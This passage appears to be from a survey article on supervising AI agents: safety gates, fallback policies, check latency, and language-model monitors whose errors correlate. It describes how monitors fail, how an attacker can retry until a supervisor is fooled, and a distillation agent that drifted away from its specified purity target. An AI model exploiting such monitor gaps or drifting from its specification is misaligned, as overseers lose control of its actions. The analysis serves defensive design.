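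The researchers trained another monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, then paired it with a fallback policy that reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs when it drove alone. The pair did little better than the unsupervised agent, because the monitor often raised the alarm too late to steer away.

Pandya and colleagues also tested a supervisor that could only advise a simulated driver, so its fallback depended on the driver agreeing to it. The advice cut failures from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent with an ordinary driver. It helped much less with a driver who listened only to urgent-sounding advice, cutting failures from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent, even though the supervisor had been told the right action.

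This method needs a fixed definition of failure and a simulator that reliably predicts whether a series of actions will end in harm, and few office tasks have either.

Unlike a car, a software agent can go back to an earlier step. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, returned failing runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and continued from there. This recovered 45 per cent of failures, compared with 16 per cent for a control that only resampled. Going back can correct an agent's reasoning but can't undo actions such as sending an email.

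### A simulated check at a distillation column

Chemical plants often have good simulators. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash set new purity targets every five minutes for a simulated column that separates two liquids. A conventional controller adjusted the flows to meet them.

Before applying a proposal, a gate copied the current state of the column and simulated the next 30 minutes. If the simulation broke any of nine limits, the gate kept the last targets it had accepted.

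Rosenthal first compared the agent without the gate to a conventional model predictive controller with fixed targets. This controller plans its moves with a linear approximation of the plant. When the column had to reach its targets from unusual operating conditions, the controller's error was 2.8 times the agent's. When the column was already on target and the feed changed, the agent's error was about ten times the controller's. In another comparison, near normal operating conditions, the agent set targets for simpler controllers. It did worse than the same controllers with fixed targets in all four tests with a changing feed.

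After the feed increased by 20 per cent, the agent in 6 of 10 runs treated the falling purity as its new target and kept lowering the target to match. The gate reduced the 95th-percentile error from 11.5 to 0.77, but it accepted the early steps of the drift because each looked safe for the next 30 minutes. By the time the gate intervened, the last accepted target was already wrong, and none of the runs examined returned to the original specification within the hour. Adding one clarifying instruction to the prompt prevented the drift in all ten runs, although a prompt can't guarantee this in other situations.

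The gate blocked 590 proposals, 534 of them because the specified purity of 99 per cent was also the upper safety limit, so even a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. In 221 cases, the gate blocked the specified targets and then replaced them with the same targets. Under one set of operating conditions, it rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs, and every run ended immediately because there was no earlier target to fall back on. Rosenthal suggests setting targets slightly inside the limits but hasn't tested this.

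The gate's simulator was also unrealistically accurate, because the "plant" was itself a simulation and the gate ran an exact copy of it. The gate's predictions still relied on the assumption that the feed wouldn't change again in the next 30 minutes.

### How large the model's errors can be

A robust conventional controller can sometimes absorb a model's mistakes without a gate. Du and Chan write the model's setting as θ = θ\* + e, where θ\* is the ideal setting and e is the error. Their stability condition has three parts:

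1. With ideal settings, the plant recovers from disturbances, and bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations. Control theorists call this input-to-state stability.
2. An error of size |e| changes the controller's command by at most L|e|, for some constant L.
3. The probability that |e| exceeds any given size has a known upper limit.

The plant then stays close to its target in a practical or statistical sense. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, because the details depend on the plant.

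Suppose the deviation from a target temperature follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + d(t), where d is the disturbance caused by the model's error. If L is 0.5 and the error never exceeds 4 degrees, d never exceeds 2. In the long run, the deviation is at most 2 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), or 4 degrees.

Du and Chan acknowledge that no current method can reliably give a general bound on a language model's errors, partly because a model may be just as confident when it is wrong. They consider conformal prediction promising. It uses past errors to set a limit that new errors will stay below with a chosen probability. However, the usual guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, and an attacker can deliberately supply cases that don't.

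Limiting the probability of large errors also doesn't limit their size. If each call has a 1 per cent chance of an error above 4 degrees and the system calls the model every five minutes, such errors will occur about three times a day. They may also persist over several calls, as when the distillation agent followed the falling purity.

A thermostat's permitted range puts a hard bound on its error. If the range is 17 to 23 degrees and includes the ideal target, the error can't exceed 6 degrees. This bound is useful because a small temperature error usually does little harm. The same approach doesn't work for an agent that chooses which database to delete, because a one-word mistake can destroy the company's records.

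### Checks that come too late

A supervisor can stop an action only if the action waits for the check. If the action is irreversible, a check that finishes afterward can only report the mistake, as when an agent sends a payment while a three-second check is still running.

Delaying the action creates a different problem when the environment keeps changing. In one of Pandya and colleagues' examples, a car travels at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle 26 metres away. If a supervisor takes two seconds to respond, the car has only 6 metres left in which to steer. Pro²Guard's checks take 5 to 30 milliseconds, during which the car would move at most 30 centimetres. The distillation column changes slowly enough for Rosenthal to allow a minute per decision.

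A supervisor's slowest check matters more than its average one. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore calls for developers to report the maximum delay. It also distinguishes stopping safely from suppressing one action, since stopping a car takes a series of further actions. When a check doesn't finish in time, the supervisor still needs a response. It can refuse a payment, but it has to switch a car to its fallback policy.

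An approval can also become outdated. *Physical AI* describes a method in which each group of proposed actions is valid for a limited time. If that time runs out, the software withholds the remaining actions until it has checked them again, and a fallback takes over in the meantime. The same rule would be useful for a bank transfer that a supervisor approved based on an old balance.

### Language models as supervisors

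A language model can serve as the fallible judge that rules about meaning require, but its mistakes add up over a long run.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's steps is harmful and the supervisor catches 99 per cent of harmful steps. The chance that a given step is both harmful and missed is 1 in 100,000. Over 10,000 steps, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5 per cent.

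A stricter supervisor would miss less, but *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found that most language-model monitors raise more false alarms when they miss less misbehaviour. When harm is rare, most alarms can be false, as with the probes for cyberattacks. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, therefore recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first. That is sensible for finding past failures, but it doesn't stop a harmful action in time.

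Adding a second supervisor helps much less if both make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

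9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8 per cent. At this level of correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

Choosing models from different families helps a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check e-commerce data. The correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 combinations together were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

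Neither experiment tested the supervision of agents. Kohli also deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable minority views. As an illustration, suppose two supervisors each miss 1 per cent of harmful steps and their misses have the same correlation of 0.39. They both miss a harmful step with probability

0.01² + 0.39 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.4 per cent,

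instead of the 0.01 per cent expected from independent supervisors. Over the same 10,000 steps, the chance that harm gets past both is 3.9 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

An agent and its supervisor can also fail to recognise the same harmful actions. If the agent usually avoids actions it recognises as harmful, the harmful ones it still takes may be those that similar models would also miss. A supervisor that catches 99 per cent of harmful actions in a general test might then catch a smaller share of this agent's. If it caught 90 per cent, the chance of it missing at least one in 10,000 steps would rise from 9.5 to 63 per cent.

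A different kind of check can reduce this overlap more than another language model would. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) gives the example of a program that mistakenly combines every row of one table with every row of another. If each table has 1,000 rows, the result has a million rows with plausible column names. A language model might accept this result, but a simple limit on the number of rows would catch it.

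### Every proposal or only the average one

A 99 per cent catch rate is an average over the test cases, but an attacker can choose other cases and keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the supervisor, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

A fixed rule can give the same protection against every proposal. In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) used several language-model agents, each responsible for one quantity, to control the ventilation of a dairy barn. In one version, a fixed set of priorities resolved every conflict between constraints, whatever the models proposed. Such a rule protects only against what it excludes. Rosenthal's gate also checked every proposal, but its limits allowed a slow drift.

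Baheri and Wei's bound covers every agent that their supervisor allows to act, including a hostile one. It permits a small risk of harm because an action's result can be random, and there is a small chance that the bound does not hold because the logs were misleading. Pro²Guard's estimates apply only to agents that behave like the one in the logs.

An operator can use a fixed rule to limit the damage from a learned supervisor's mistakes. For example, a language model could judge whether each refund request is genuine, while ordinary software caps total refunds at $1,000 a day. If an attacker found a message that fooled the model every time, the company would lose at most $1,000 a day.
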